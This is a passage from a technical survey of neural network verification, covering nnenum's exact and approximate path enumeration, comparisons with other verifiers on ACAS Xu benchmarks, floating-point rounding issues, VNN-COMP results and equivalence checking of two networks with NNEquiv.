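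The filter saves less time as the zonotope becomes looser. On property 3 for network 1-1, adding the filter to the witness method cut the time from 116 seconds to 80. Property 3 covers a small set of inputs, with the other aircraft almost directly ahead and within a narrow range of distances. On property 1 for the same network, the filter saved only 7 of 166 seconds. After many splits, a zonotope computed without any of the cuts is far larger than the piece it encloses, and its ranges nearly always include zero.

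With the filter and the witness together, the program solved about 145 of the 180 instances. The full table of times shows that the witness method solved the same instances without the filter, so at this stage the filter only sped up the easier ones.

### Checking a whole layer at once

The program can check each neuron when its turn comes, or check the whole layer as soon as a piece enters it. Suppose neuron 40 is on everywhere in a piece, but five earlier neurons in the layer split the piece into 32 parts. If the program waits until neuron 40's turn, it has to check the neuron 32 times. If it checks before the splits, it only has to check once, because a neuron that is on everywhere in a piece is also on everywhere in any part of it.

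The early check saves no work when a neuron is unstable, since the program has to check it again after each split. The 2019 program never updated a layer's ranges, but the new version recomputes the ranges of the undecided neurons in both halves after every split. Storing and copying the ranges takes some extra time and memory, but Bak and colleagues still found a modest gain. On property 1 for network 1-1, the time fell from 159 seconds to 129.

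### Shrinking the zonotope

The zonotope filter would be more useful if the zonotope kept up with the cuts. It cannot represent them exactly, but the program can make it smaller after each split. To do so, it gives the zonotope the same centre c and generator matrix G as the star set, and gives each variable αⱼ its own lower bound lⱼ and upper bound uⱼ instead of −1 and 1. The largest value of coordinate i is then

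cᵢ + Σⱼ max(Gᵢⱼlⱼ, Gᵢⱼuⱼ),

and the smallest value has min in place of max. The two sets now differ only in the values they allow for α. The star set uses its predicate P, and the zonotope uses the box with sides from lⱼ to uⱼ. As long as the box contains P, the zonotope contains the star set. Sharing c and G also means that the program has to store them only once.

For example, the cut α₁ + 2α₂ ≤ 1 shrinks the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] to [0, 1] × [0, 0.5]. The left-hand side is smallest at the corner (0, 0). From there, α₁ alone can increase to 1, its existing upper bound, before it reaches the cut, so its range stays the same. α₂ alone can increase only to 0.5, because 2 × 0.5 = 1.

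A later neuron might have the input α₂ − 0.7. On the old box, this input ranged from −0.7 to 0.3, so the program would have had to solve a linear program to determine its sign. On the new box, it ranges from −0.7 to −0.2, so the program can set the neuron's output to zero without solving one.

The same method works for any cut f·α ≤ g. The program first finds the corner of the box where f·α is smallest, using the lower bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each variable with a negative one. If this corner violates the inequality, the piece is empty. Otherwise, the program takes one variable at a time, holds the others at their corner values, and solves f·α = g for it. If the solution lies within the variable's current bounds, it replaces the bound opposite the corner. This removes no valid points, because the corner values of the other variables give this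 variable the widest range the cut allows.

Some cuts leave the box unchanged. The split in R runs along the diagonal of the square, so the smallest box around either triangle is still the square. Two cuts can also shrink the box together when neither does alone. The cuts α₂ ≤ α₁ and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 each leave points with α₂ = 1 in the unit square, but a point that satisfies both has α₂ ≤ 0.5. The rule does not find this smaller box because it handles one cut at a time.

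Linear programming finds the tightest box for any number of cuts, but it requires two linear programs per variable, or ten after every split of an ACAS Xu piece. Bak and colleagues tried both methods. On property 1 for network 1-1, contraction by linear programming reduced the time from 129 seconds to 65, and the simple rule reduced it to 50. On property 3 for the same network, linear programming increased the time from 58 seconds to 103, while the simple rule left it at 58. Overall, the simple rule was the better choice for these benchmarks, despite being less accurate. They expected both methods to take longer on networks with more inputs, especially linear programming.

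### Parallel search and the combined effect

The last change was to run the search on several processor threads. Each thread keeps its own list of pieces and searches it depth-first. From time to time the threads share the lengths of their lists, and if one has run out of work, the others move some of their pieces to a common queue. Together, the threads cover the same pieces as a search on one thread.

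This table gives the times for two properties of network 1-1 as Bak and colleagues added each change. Both properties hold, so every version has to follow all the paths.

| Version | Property 1 (seconds) | Property 3 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, copied sets | over 600 | 561 |
| Depth-first, copied sets | over 600 | 526 |
| Bounds instead of copies | 399 | 232 |
| Bounds with witness | 166 | 116 |
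| Bounds with zonotope filter, no witness | 359 | 125 |
| Witness and zonotope filter | 159 | 80 |
| Whole layer checked at once | 129 | 58 |
| Contraction by linear programs | 65 | 103 |
| Contraction by the simple rule | 50 | 58 |
| Simple rule, 12 threads | 10 | 12 |

The table also shows that the benefit of each change depends on the instance. The filter and the witness helped almost equally on property 3, but nearly all the improvement on property 1 came from the witness. Adding contraction made the filter effective on property 1 as well.

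With a single thread and the simple rule, the program solved all of the 180 instances except 14, which were all for property 1. The parallel version solved all 180. Its slowest instance, property 1 on network 4-6, took 408 seconds.

On properties that hold, 12 threads on the laptop's six cores typically made the program about five times as fast. On violated properties, the effect was erratic. The time for property 2 on network 2-7 fell from 30 seconds to 0.9, but on network 3-6 it rose from 2 seconds to 5. The search ends at the first counterexample, so how long it takes depends on which pieces the threads process first.

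Property 2 on network 4-2 was a harder test. In an earlier evaluation by other researchers, every tool had run out of memory or failed to finish it in 55 minutes. A single thread on the laptop took 655 seconds to follow the 484,555 paths. A rented server with 48 cores took about 15 seconds, following more than 30,000 paths per second. On both machines, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the running time, up to the number of physical cores.

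### Comparison with other tools

Bak and colleagues ran three other verifiers on the same laptop and the same 180 instances. NNV was the original star-set program. Marabou is the faster successor to Reluplex. Neurify bounds the network's possible outputs using intervals and splits the problem when these bounds are too loose. The tools agreed wherever they finished, but only nnenum solved every instance within ten minutes. NNV solved only the 90 instances of properties 3 and 4.

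Neurify was the closest competitor. It solved all but seven instances, all on property 2. The network violates the property in five of those seven, and nnenum found four of the five counterexamples within about two seconds.

Neurify was faster on many easy instances, finishing 80 of them in the 0.6 seconds that nnenum took to start Python. It was also faster on property 1 for every network, taking 0.1 seconds on network 1-1 compared with 10 for nnenum. On properties 2 to 4, nnenum was generally faster on instances that took more than about two seconds.

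Property 1 suits Neurify because the unsafe outputs are far from anything the network produces. The property fails if the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds 1,500, but on network 1-1 that score is always below 1. Bak and colleagues also thought the property was odd, since the system chooses its advice by comparing scores, so the size of any one score doesn't matter.

The network R shows why the distance matters. A single zonotope gives a range of 0 to 3 for its output. If outputs of 2.2 or more are unsafe, this range is too loose, and a verifier that uses approximations has to refine it. If only outputs above 1,500 are unsafe, the same range proves that R is safe. In general, an approximation is good enough when its error is smaller than the distance between the network's true outputs and the unsafe set, so a large distance allows a very coarse calculation that takes little compute. Path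 enumeration calculates the outputs exactly whatever the distance, so in R it has to process both pieces in either case.

The remaining properties each apply to one network, and the tools could run for hours on these. Property 6 covers two separate boxes of inputs, which Bak and colleagues tested one at a time. The times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool gave no result.

| Property | Network | Holds? | nnenum | Neurify | NNV | Marabou |
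|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1-1 | yes | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first box | 1-1 | yes | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second box | 1-1 | yes | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | 1-9 | no | 5,948 | 804 | – | – |
| 8 | 2-9 | no | 0.7 | 64 | – | – |
| 9 | 3-3 | yes | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | 4-5 | yes | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

Neurify was faster on five of these seven rows, though by only a second on property 5. Its largest lead in minutes was on property 7, which covers the entire input space. There, nnenum took an hour and 39 minutes and followed hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation, while Neurify needed about 13 minutes.

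The ranking was reversed on property 9. Bak and colleagues also tested ERAN, which combines approximation with an exact integer-programming solver, on this property, the only ACAS Xu property it supported at the time. ERAN took 318 seconds and nnenum took 88. The comparison favored ERAN, because its settings for this property already specified dividing the inputs into 6,300 regions, and its time does not include finding that number.

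Both nnenum and NNV followed 338,600 paths on property 9, but nnenum was more than 140 times as fast. Anyone who compared only NNV with Neurify and ERAN would have concluded that enumeration was much slower. Bak and colleagues read their result partly as a criticism of the approximating tools of the time, which should have been able to beat a program that lists hundreds of thousands of paths one by one.

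Approximation without refinement was a poor alternative to exact enumeration on these networks. NNV has a mode that encloses the output in a single star set and never splits. This mode proved only 68 of the 180 instances, and exact enumeration was also quick on all of those. The largest difference in runtime was on property 3 for network 3-3, where enumeration took 3.1 seconds and the single-star mode took 1.2.

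All of this evidence comes from one family of small networks with five inputs. Bak and colleagues acknowledged that they might have tuned their program to these networks, but argued that the networks resemble others used for control. They did not recommend enumeration for large perception networks, which process images. Their program could handle networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs if the permitted change to the image was small enough, but with larger changes the number of paths soon became too large. Even a hundredfold speedup is not enough if a slightly larger input set has a thousand times as many paths. They expected approximation with refinement to work best for such networks.

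### Rounding errors

The proofs that these methods are correct assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. nnenum does not guarantee that its answers remain correct despite this rounding. Bak and colleagues explained that they lacked a linear-programming solver that was both fast and able to round outward (upper bounds up and lower bounds down). They used GLPK, a free solver. According to Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum still used GLPK in 2025, with the commercial solver Gurobi as an option.

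Rounding occurs both in the verifier's calculations and in the network when it runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists nnenum among the many tools that assume exact arithmetic in both.

In the verifier, rounding can make a neuron appear stable when it is not. If the true minimum of a neuron's input is −10⁻⁹ but the solver returns zero, the program treats the neuron as always on and uses a slightly wrong formula for the inputs on which it is off. The error is usually harmless, but the result is no longer strictly a proof. Rounding can also affect the final comparison with the unsafe set, where the solver may report that two sets do not meet when they barely touch.

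Some tools guard against this. The verifier PyRAT rounds its intervals outward. Marabou can write a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe a checker for these proofs that uses exact arithmetic, and note that the precision makes it slower.

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would prove its result for the mathematical network, which differs slightly from the program that runs on the aircraft. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different answers, so a network's output depends on the order in which the computer adds its terms. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the program that runs the implementation gap. They point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks,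 does not specify the order of operations. Parallel hardware can also change the order from one run to the next.

Someone can deliberately make the gap large. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that correct bounds on a network's exact output may fail to contain the output of the deployed network. They then built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the calculations. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least some of these networks. They did not test nnenum.

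The errors appear to be much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray studied a program that certifies that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification. The program uses exact arithmetic and its code is formally proven, but Murray still found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. These certificates covered changes of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in total size. A search starting from the test images found no false certificates at the sizes normally used for these classifiers. Some appeared at those sizes after Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, which reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than two percentage points. A proof in exact arithmetic is therefore fairly good evidence about a network that comes from a trusted source and satisfies its property by a wide margin, but much weaker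 evidence about a network from an unknown source.

To account for rounding, Murray calculates how far it can move the outputs and requires the property to hold by at least that margin. This reduced the share of certified inputs only slightly on five of six classifiers, but by 27 percentage points on the sixth. The same idea could in principle extend a result from path enumeration to the deployed network. For example, the output of R never exceeds 2, so a proof that it stays below 2.2 leaves a margin of 0.2, far more than rounding could move the output of a network with two hidden neurons. If a property barely holds on a network with 300 neurons, the effect of rounding would have to be calculated carefully.

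A more direct approach is to verify the network's program code, including its floating-point operations, but so far this works poorly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% and a wrong answer for 3%. Manino and colleagues also translated problems from the neural network competition into C. For 2 of 208 violated properties, none of the known counterexamples worked in the C code.

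*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of the field's standard language for writing properties, in which users can mark a query as real-valued. This mark lets a verifier assume exact arithmetic and serves as a warning that the answer may not hold for the network when it runs.

The annual competition has also changed its rules. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that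 proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the status of a counterexample very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

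## nnenum: zonotope approximation with refinement

The exact mode of nnenum follows every path, even when a much rougher calculation would prove the property. Bak therefore added approximation to the tool, as described in *nnenum* (2021). At an unstable neuron, the program can enclose both sides of the ReLU in one larger set instead of splitting. This keeps the number of sets the same, but the larger set is an over-approximation. If that set is too loose to prove the property, the program has to split after all.

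### Enclosing a ReLU in a parallelogram

Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the neuron's output against z is a bent line that goes from (l, 0) to the origin and then to (u, u). A zonotope cannot match this line exactly, but a parallelogram, which is a zonotope, can contain it.

Take a parallelogram with vertical sides at z = l and z = u, a bottom edge y = λz and a top edge y = λz + h. The bottom edge stays on or below the ReLU for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The top edge must stay on or above it. Because the ReLU bends upwards, a straight line that is above it at both ends is above it everywhere in between, so only the ends matter. At z = l the ReLU equals 0, which requires h ≥ −λl. At z = u it equals u, which requires h ≥ (1 − λ)u. A steeper slope raises the limit at the left end and lowers the limit at the right end, so h can be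 smallest where the two limits are equal:

−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The neuron's output therefore lies in

λz + [0, −λl].

With this slope, the top edge passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), and the bottom edge touches the ReLU at the origin. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) builds the same parallelogram. Its example has l = −1 and u = 1, so λ is 0.5 and the centre of the parallelogram is at (0, 0.25). Teuber and colleagues, who built NNEquiv, trace the method to earlier work by Singh and colleagues.

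The interval [0, −λl] has midpoint μ = −λl/2, so the output equals λz + μ + μβ for some β between −1 and 1. To store this result for neuron i in a zonotope, the program multiplies entry i of the centre and row i of the generator matrix by λ, adds μ to entry i of the centre, and appends one generator with μ in position i and zeros elsewhere. The older variables still identify the input. In the real network the input also determines β, but in the zonotope β can take any value in this range, which introduces the unreachable points.

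### The bound on R

The network R(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has one unstable neuron on the unit square. After the first affine map, the zonotope has centre (1, 0) and generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first neuron's input is never negative, so ReLU leaves that coordinate unchanged. The second neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, which gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. The program halves the second coordinate, adds 0.25 to its centre and appends the generator (0, 0.25). The centre is now (1, 0.25), and the older generators are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, −0.25).

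The output layer adds the two coordinates. This gives a centre of 1.25 and generators of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, so the output lies between 0 and 2.5. Written in terms of the inputs, the zonotope contains every value in

1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + [0, 0.5].

The exact range is 0 to 2. Athavale and colleagues give a range of 0 to 3 for the same network because they use an error term twice as large. Their range is sound but looser than necessary.

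The bound of 2.5 does not prove that R stays below 2.2. The approximation reaches 2.5 at the input (1, 1) with the error at its maximum of 0.5, but running R on (1, 1) gives 2, so this input is not a counterexample. The program settles the question by splitting the second neuron. The output is then 2x₁ on one piece and x₁ + x₂ on the other, as in exact enumeration, and the closed formula for zonotopes shows without any linear programs that neither exceeds 2.

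### Other slopes and the triangle

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid parallelogram if h is large enough to satisfy both limits. A slope of 0 gives the flat band from 0 to u, and a slope of 1 gives the band z + [0, −l]. On R, both bands give an output range of 0 to 3. The slope u/(u − l) gives the parallelogram with the smallest area, −lu.

The approximation with the smallest area does not always give the best bound on later quantities. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the flat band keeps the output at or above 0, whereas the parallelogram with slope 0.5 allows outputs down to −0.5. nnenum combines three types of zonotope. Each contains every value the network can reach, so a bound from any of them is valid, and nnenum can use the tightest.

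The smallest convex set that contains the bent line is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is −lu/2, half that of the parallelogram. A star set can represent the triangle, as *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* explains. The program adds a variable for the neuron's output and constrains it to be at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l).

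The triangle requires more computation because the verifier needs linear programs to find later bounds, and every approximated neuron adds a variable to them. For an ACAS Xu network, the linear programs start with five variables and could reach 305 if the verifier approximated all 300 neurons. The triangle is also more accurate only at the bottom, since it has the same top edge as the parallelogram. On R, the triangle also gives an upper bound of 2.5, so it does not prove the property either.

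### How errors accumulate

The height of the parallelogram, −lu/(u − l), grows in proportion to the neuron's range when l and u scale together. An error in one layer widens the ranges in the next layer, which makes the parallelograms there taller and adds more error. According to Teuber and colleagues, Bak calls this an error snowball.

Loose ranges also make stable neurons look unstable, which adds error in neurons that needed no approximation. Suppose the output of R feeds into another neuron, ReLU(R(x) − 2.2). The true input of this neuron ranges from −2.2 to −0.2, so its output is always 0. The zonotope for R gives a range of −2.2 to 0.3 instead, so the program has to treat the neuron as unstable. The formula gives λ = 0.3/2.5 = 0.12 and a height of 0.264, and the approximated output ranges from −0.264 to 0.3.

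Teuber and colleagues call such a neuron a ghost split, because it looks unstable only as a result of earlier approximations. Splitting it is wasted effort. In the example, one of the two pieces would contain only points where R(x) is at least 2.2, and no input produces such a value. The program may still have to carry that piece through the rest of the network, because it cannot detect from the approximation that the piece is empty.

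Only the first neuron that looks unstable is certain to be unstable, because no approximation comes before it. This makes it a natural place to start refining.

### Why refinement can be slower than enumeration

The classic refinement loop approximates every unstable neuron and checks the property. If the check fails, the loop splits the first unstable neuron, approximates the unstable neurons after it on both halves, and checks again. This continues until every piece passes or one yields a real counterexample. The loop is complete because each split makes one more neuron exact, so after enough splits no approximation remains and the pieces are the same as in exact enumeration.

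In *nnenum*, Bak reports that applying this classic approach directly to neural networks makes verification slower, because the approximation errors cascade. Teuber and colleagues say Bak's experiments show that the loop sometimes takes longer than exact analysis. In their own benchmarks with two networks, the loop also took longer on some but brought an improvement on others.

For example, suppose the approximation is accurate enough only on pieces that have gone through ten splits. The loop fails once on the whole input set, twice on its halves, four times on its quarters, and so on, for a total of 1,023 failures before it succeeds on the 1,024 smallest pieces. Exact enumeration makes the same splits without the failed attempts. If few neurons are still unstable on those pieces, exact enumeration also has little work left after the tenth split.

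The failed attempts near the start take the most computation. The set is large there, so many neurons look unstable, including ghosts. Each of these neurons adds a generator, and the program multiplies all the generators by the weight matrices of every remaining layer. If the attempt fails, the program discards most of this work.

Refinement does much better when the approximation succeeds early. A piece with 20 unstable neurons still ahead of it could split into as many as 2²⁰ (about a million) paths, and one successful approximation proves the property for all of them. The loop's total time depends on how much time these successes save and how much the failed approximations take.

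### Execution-guided over-approximation

Bak's alternative, execution-guided over-approximation, starts from a concrete execution, an ordinary run on a single input, rather than from the coarsest possible description of the network. The search makes exact splits at the unstable neurons along the way, as in exact enumeration, and approximates only later, when the pieces are smaller.

Starting with exact splits keeps the early layers free of error. When the program starts approximating, the ranges are narrower, so the parallelograms are smaller and add fewer unreachable points. Errors also have fewer layers left to build up in.

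In the extended example, suppose we want to prove that ReLU(R(x) − 2.2) never reaches 0.1. A search that starts with approximation finds two apparently unstable neurons and gets an upper bound of 0.3, which is too loose. It then splits the second neuron of R and succeeds on both pieces, for a total of three passes. A search that starts with the exact split needs only the two successful passes. On both pieces R(x) is at most 2, so the last neuron is clearly off and no longer appears unstable.

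Starting with exact splits can also waste computation. For example, one approximation of the whole square is enough to prove that R stays below 2.6, without any splits. A good strategy has to switch to approximation early enough to avoid a large number of paths but late enough to avoid repeated failed approximations. In the 2020 talk, Bak said that neither splitting nor approximation is always best, and that the challenge is choosing between them. Teuber and colleagues faced the same problem when they extended the method to two networks.

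The finished tool uses several levels of accuracy. Zonotopes need little computation and can settle the easier pieces, star sets with triangles give tighter bounds but need more computation, and ReLU splitting removes the error. Several processor cores share the splitting, as in the exact mode. The tool can also run standard attacks from the Foolbox software library, which search for an input that violates the property. An attack cannot prove a property, but it can find a violation long before the search through the sets does.

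The improvements to exact enumeration also help with approximation. For example, the program needs bounds on each neuron's input before it can draw a parallelogram, so computing these bounds faster speeds up the approximation, and tightening them makes it tighter.

### Gains on the ACAS Xu networks

The first international competition for these tools was held in the summer of 2020. The organisers did not rank the tools. According to SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two of them, the main purpose was to standardise and share benchmarks. Six tools submitted results for 186 ACAS Xu instances. Bak reports in the *nnenum* code repository that nnenum was the only tool to verify them all, taking less than 10 seconds for each. According to the 2021 paper, it was sometimes orders of magnitude faster than the others.

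The exact mode, run on a laptop, was far slower on the hardest instances and took more than an hour and a half on property 7. The competition version ran on a different machine, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. For property 7, some of the gain may come from the attacks, since a single bad input is enough to disprove the property.

Property 2 on network 4-2 is a better test of approximation because the property holds, so an attack cannot settle it by finding a counterexample. Exact enumeration had needed about 15 seconds even on a 48-core server. In the 2021 competition, nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds. VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* list four other tools that proved it: Venus2 in 10.5 seconds, VeriNet in 41.1, OVAL in 62.5 and α,β-CROWN in 64.8. Six more tools ran out of time. These figures cover only one difficult instance.

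### Later competitions

The competition soon moved beyond small control networks. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that networks and properties became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. Bak's team extended nnenum to keep up. In 2022, for example, nnenum began to convert max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, into layers of ReLUs, using the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that this let the tool analyse more networks, including the image classifier VGGNet.

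nnenum entered four benchmarks in 2022 and six in 2023. It entered ten in 2024, as *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) shows, and came fourth overall. In 2025 it entered twelve and came sixth of seven. Kaulen and colleagues also considered another way of scoring the 2025 results, under which nnenum and NNV swap places.

These overall places depend heavily on how many kinds of network a tool supports. In 2025, the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, the others received a proportional share, and the scores were added up. A tool earned nothing on a benchmark it did not enter, and nnenum entered only 10 of the 16 in the regular track. By 2025, every correct answer within the time limit also earned the same number of points, whereas in 2021 nnenum had received 12 points for its fast proof on network 4-2, compared with 10 for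 α,β-CROWN. Sixth place overall is therefore weak evidence of how well nnenum handles ACAS Xu.

Most of the leading tools in 2025 used graphics processors (GPUs), which can perform the same calculation on thousands of pieces at once. nnenum and PyRAT ran on ordinary processors, and PyRAT came third, so a GPU was not essential for ranking highly.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won every competition from 2021 to 2025 (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*). Like nnenum, it computes bounds that may be loose and splits neurons when the bounds fail to prove the property.

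The general scheme is branch and bound, which *Learning to Split* (2025) describes as a tree whose root is the original verification problem. At each node, the verifier computes a bound and stops exploring that branch if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it picks a ReLU that is still unstable and creates two child nodes, one with the neuron on and one with it off. In the worst case, the tree grows until its leaves are the network's individual paths.

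α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with straight lines instead of sets. To find an upper bound on an output, it works backwards from the output to the input. Whenever it reaches an unstable ReLU, it replaces the ReLU with a line above it if the neuron's coefficient is positive, or with a line below it if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and the largest value of a linear function on a box is easy to calculate.

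The upper line is the top edge of the parallelogram. On R it bounds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5. The maximum of this bound is again 2.5, so the verifier still has to split the second neuron to finish the proof.

The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. For z between −1 and 1, a slope of 0 gives the exact minimum of ReLU(z), which is 0. For ReLU(z) − z, a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −1, whereas a slope of 1 gives the exact minimum of 0. The parallelogram with slope 0.5 would give −0.5 in both cases. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of many neurons together by gradient ascent, which improves them in small repeated steps, as in training. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the program can stop adjusting them at any time.

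The β in α,β-CROWN refers to how the tool handles splits. It adds a multiple of each split's linear constraint to the function it bounds, while nnenum adds the constraint itself to the star set and then calls a linear-programming solver.

Suppose a later neuron has input x₁ − 0.5x₂ on the piece of the square where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Without the constraint, the maximum is 1, at the corner (1, 0), which is outside the piece. Since x₁ − x₂ is never positive on the piece, subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0 cannot make the function smaller there. With β = 0.5, the function becomes 0.5x₁, whose maximum on the whole square is 0.5. This is also the true maximum on the piece, reached at (1, 1). The program also uses gradients to search for good values of β, a method that suits a GPU much better than linear programming does.

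A branch-and-bound verifier can also split unstable neurons in any layer at any time, whereas nnenum splits a neuron when a set reaches it. The verifier can therefore try to choose the neuron that will tighten the final bound most. A good choice can remove a large part of the tree, but a poor one doubles the work for little gain. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to guide this choice.

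The other leading tools in 2025 also combined bounds with splits. NeuralSAT, in second place, added a technique from logic solvers for learning from combinations of neuron states that have already led to a contradiction. PyRAT and CORA, in third and fourth place, used zonotopes, and both can split the input box instead of a neuron.

Input splitting keeps every piece a box, so no constraints accumulate, but it may need more pieces. On R, cutting the square at x₁ = 0.5 lowers the bound from 2.5 to about 2.33. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0.5 lowers it to 2.25. A third cut, at x₁ = 0.75 in the top right quarter, lowers it to about 2.17, which proves that R stays below 2.2. The proof uses four boxes, compared with two pieces after a single neuron split. Input splitting is most practical for networks such as ACAS Xu, which have few inputs and hundreds of neurons.

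The two designs have since grown more alike. In 2023, nnenum gained support for linear upper and lower bounds similar to CROWN's, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). In 2025, α,β-CROWN gained a method called Clip-and-Verify. It uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region that no longer matter and to tighten the bounds inside the network, much as nnenum's exact mode shrinks the box around a piece after each split. According to the team's own figures in Kaulen and colleagues' report, the method can more than halve both the size of the problem and the total running time on one difficult task, verifying networks that certify the stability of a control system.

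## NNEquiv: enumerating the paths of two networks

NNEquiv extends geometric path enumeration from one network to two. Teuber and colleagues built it in 2021 from parts of the Python code that Bak and colleagues had written for single networks. NNEquiv takes a reference network R, a test network T and a set of inputs, and either proves that the two networks are equivalent on those inputs or finds an input where they are not. R and T may have different numbers of layers and neurons, but they must have the same input and output dimensions.

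### Why output sets are not enough

Exact enumeration gives the complete output set of a network, but comparing the output sets of R and T cannot show that the networks are equivalent, because two functions can have the same output set and still disagree almost everywhere. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x and 1 − x both produce every value from 0 to 1, but they differ by 1 at x = 0 and at x = 1.

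A verifier that knows only the two networks' output ranges has to allow for one network producing its highest output on the same input for which the other produces its lowest. This never underestimates the difference, but it can overestimate it badly. Two identical copies of the function x, each with a range from 0 to 1, always differ by 0, but subtracting their ranges gives −1 to 1. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of 2.1x and 2x for inputs between −1 and 1. Subtracting the ranges gives −4.1 to 4.1, but the true difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

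The same thing happens with the running pair,

R(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

T(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.8x₂).

On the unit square, the outputs of R range from 0 to 2 and those of T from 0 to 2.2. T reaches 2.2 on some input where R is at most 2, so the networks differ by at least 0.2 there. They cannot differ by more than 2.2 on any input. The ranges alone do not determine whether R and T are ε-equivalent for any ε above 0.2 and up to 2.2.

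The ranges do not show which input produced which output. Star sets record this for a single network, because the variables α identify the input. To compare two networks, a verifier has to record it for both at once.

### Stitching the networks together

One way to do this is to stitch R and T into a single larger network. Both halves read the same inputs, the neurons of each half are connected only to neurons in the same half, and a final layer subtracts the outputs of one half from those of the other. For the running pair, the stitched network is

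D(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.8x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

R and T are ε-equivalent if D(x) always lies strictly between −ε and ε. This is an ordinary safety property of a single network, so any verifier for ReLU networks can check it, and exact enumeration gives the right answer.

Verifiers that approximate do much worse on stitched networks. Paulsen and colleagues stitched a network to an identical copy of itself and tried to prove, with two such tools, ReluVal and DeepPoly, that the difference between their outputs is close to zero. ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly does not refine its approximation, so it cannot prove the property however long it runs.

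For example, the zonotope for R on the unit square contains every value in 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + [0, 0.5], where the interval is the approximation error of the second neuron. Subtracting one copy from the other cancels the terms in x₁ and x₂, but the two errors are independent, so the computed difference ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Athavale and colleagues show on a small network that tracking the difference itself gives exactly 0.

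In another example by Paulsen and colleagues, the second network is a copy of the first with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting the networks' output ranges bounds the difference between their outputs to [−25.76, 22.93]. Combining the networks into one narrows this only to [−21.36, 19.13].

Exact enumeration does not have this problem because it makes no approximations, but Teuber and colleagues object that stitching the networks together makes it slower. Two ACAS Xu networks with 50 neurons per layer become one network with 100 neurons per layer. The weight matrix between two hidden layers has 10,000 entries, compared with 5,000 for the two separate matrices combined. The additional 5,000 are zeros because the halves are not connected, but a program still multiplies by them unless it is written to skip them.

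Networks with different depths also need padding. If R has six hidden layers and T has three, the values in T have to pass unchanged through three extra layers before the final subtraction. This is easy because ReLU outputs are never negative, so another ReLU doesn't change them. But the program has to process the extra layers for every piece. Teuber and colleagues note that this would cancel out any time saved by T being smaller, and a smaller T is often the reason for the comparison.

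Stitching remains common. According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), most existing methods for properties that involve several runs of a network make a separate copy of the network for each run. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing properties, assumed a single network, so people merged their networks before verification. *VNN-LIB 2.0* criticises this merging because it prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies and because the merged file they check is not one of the files that people deploy.

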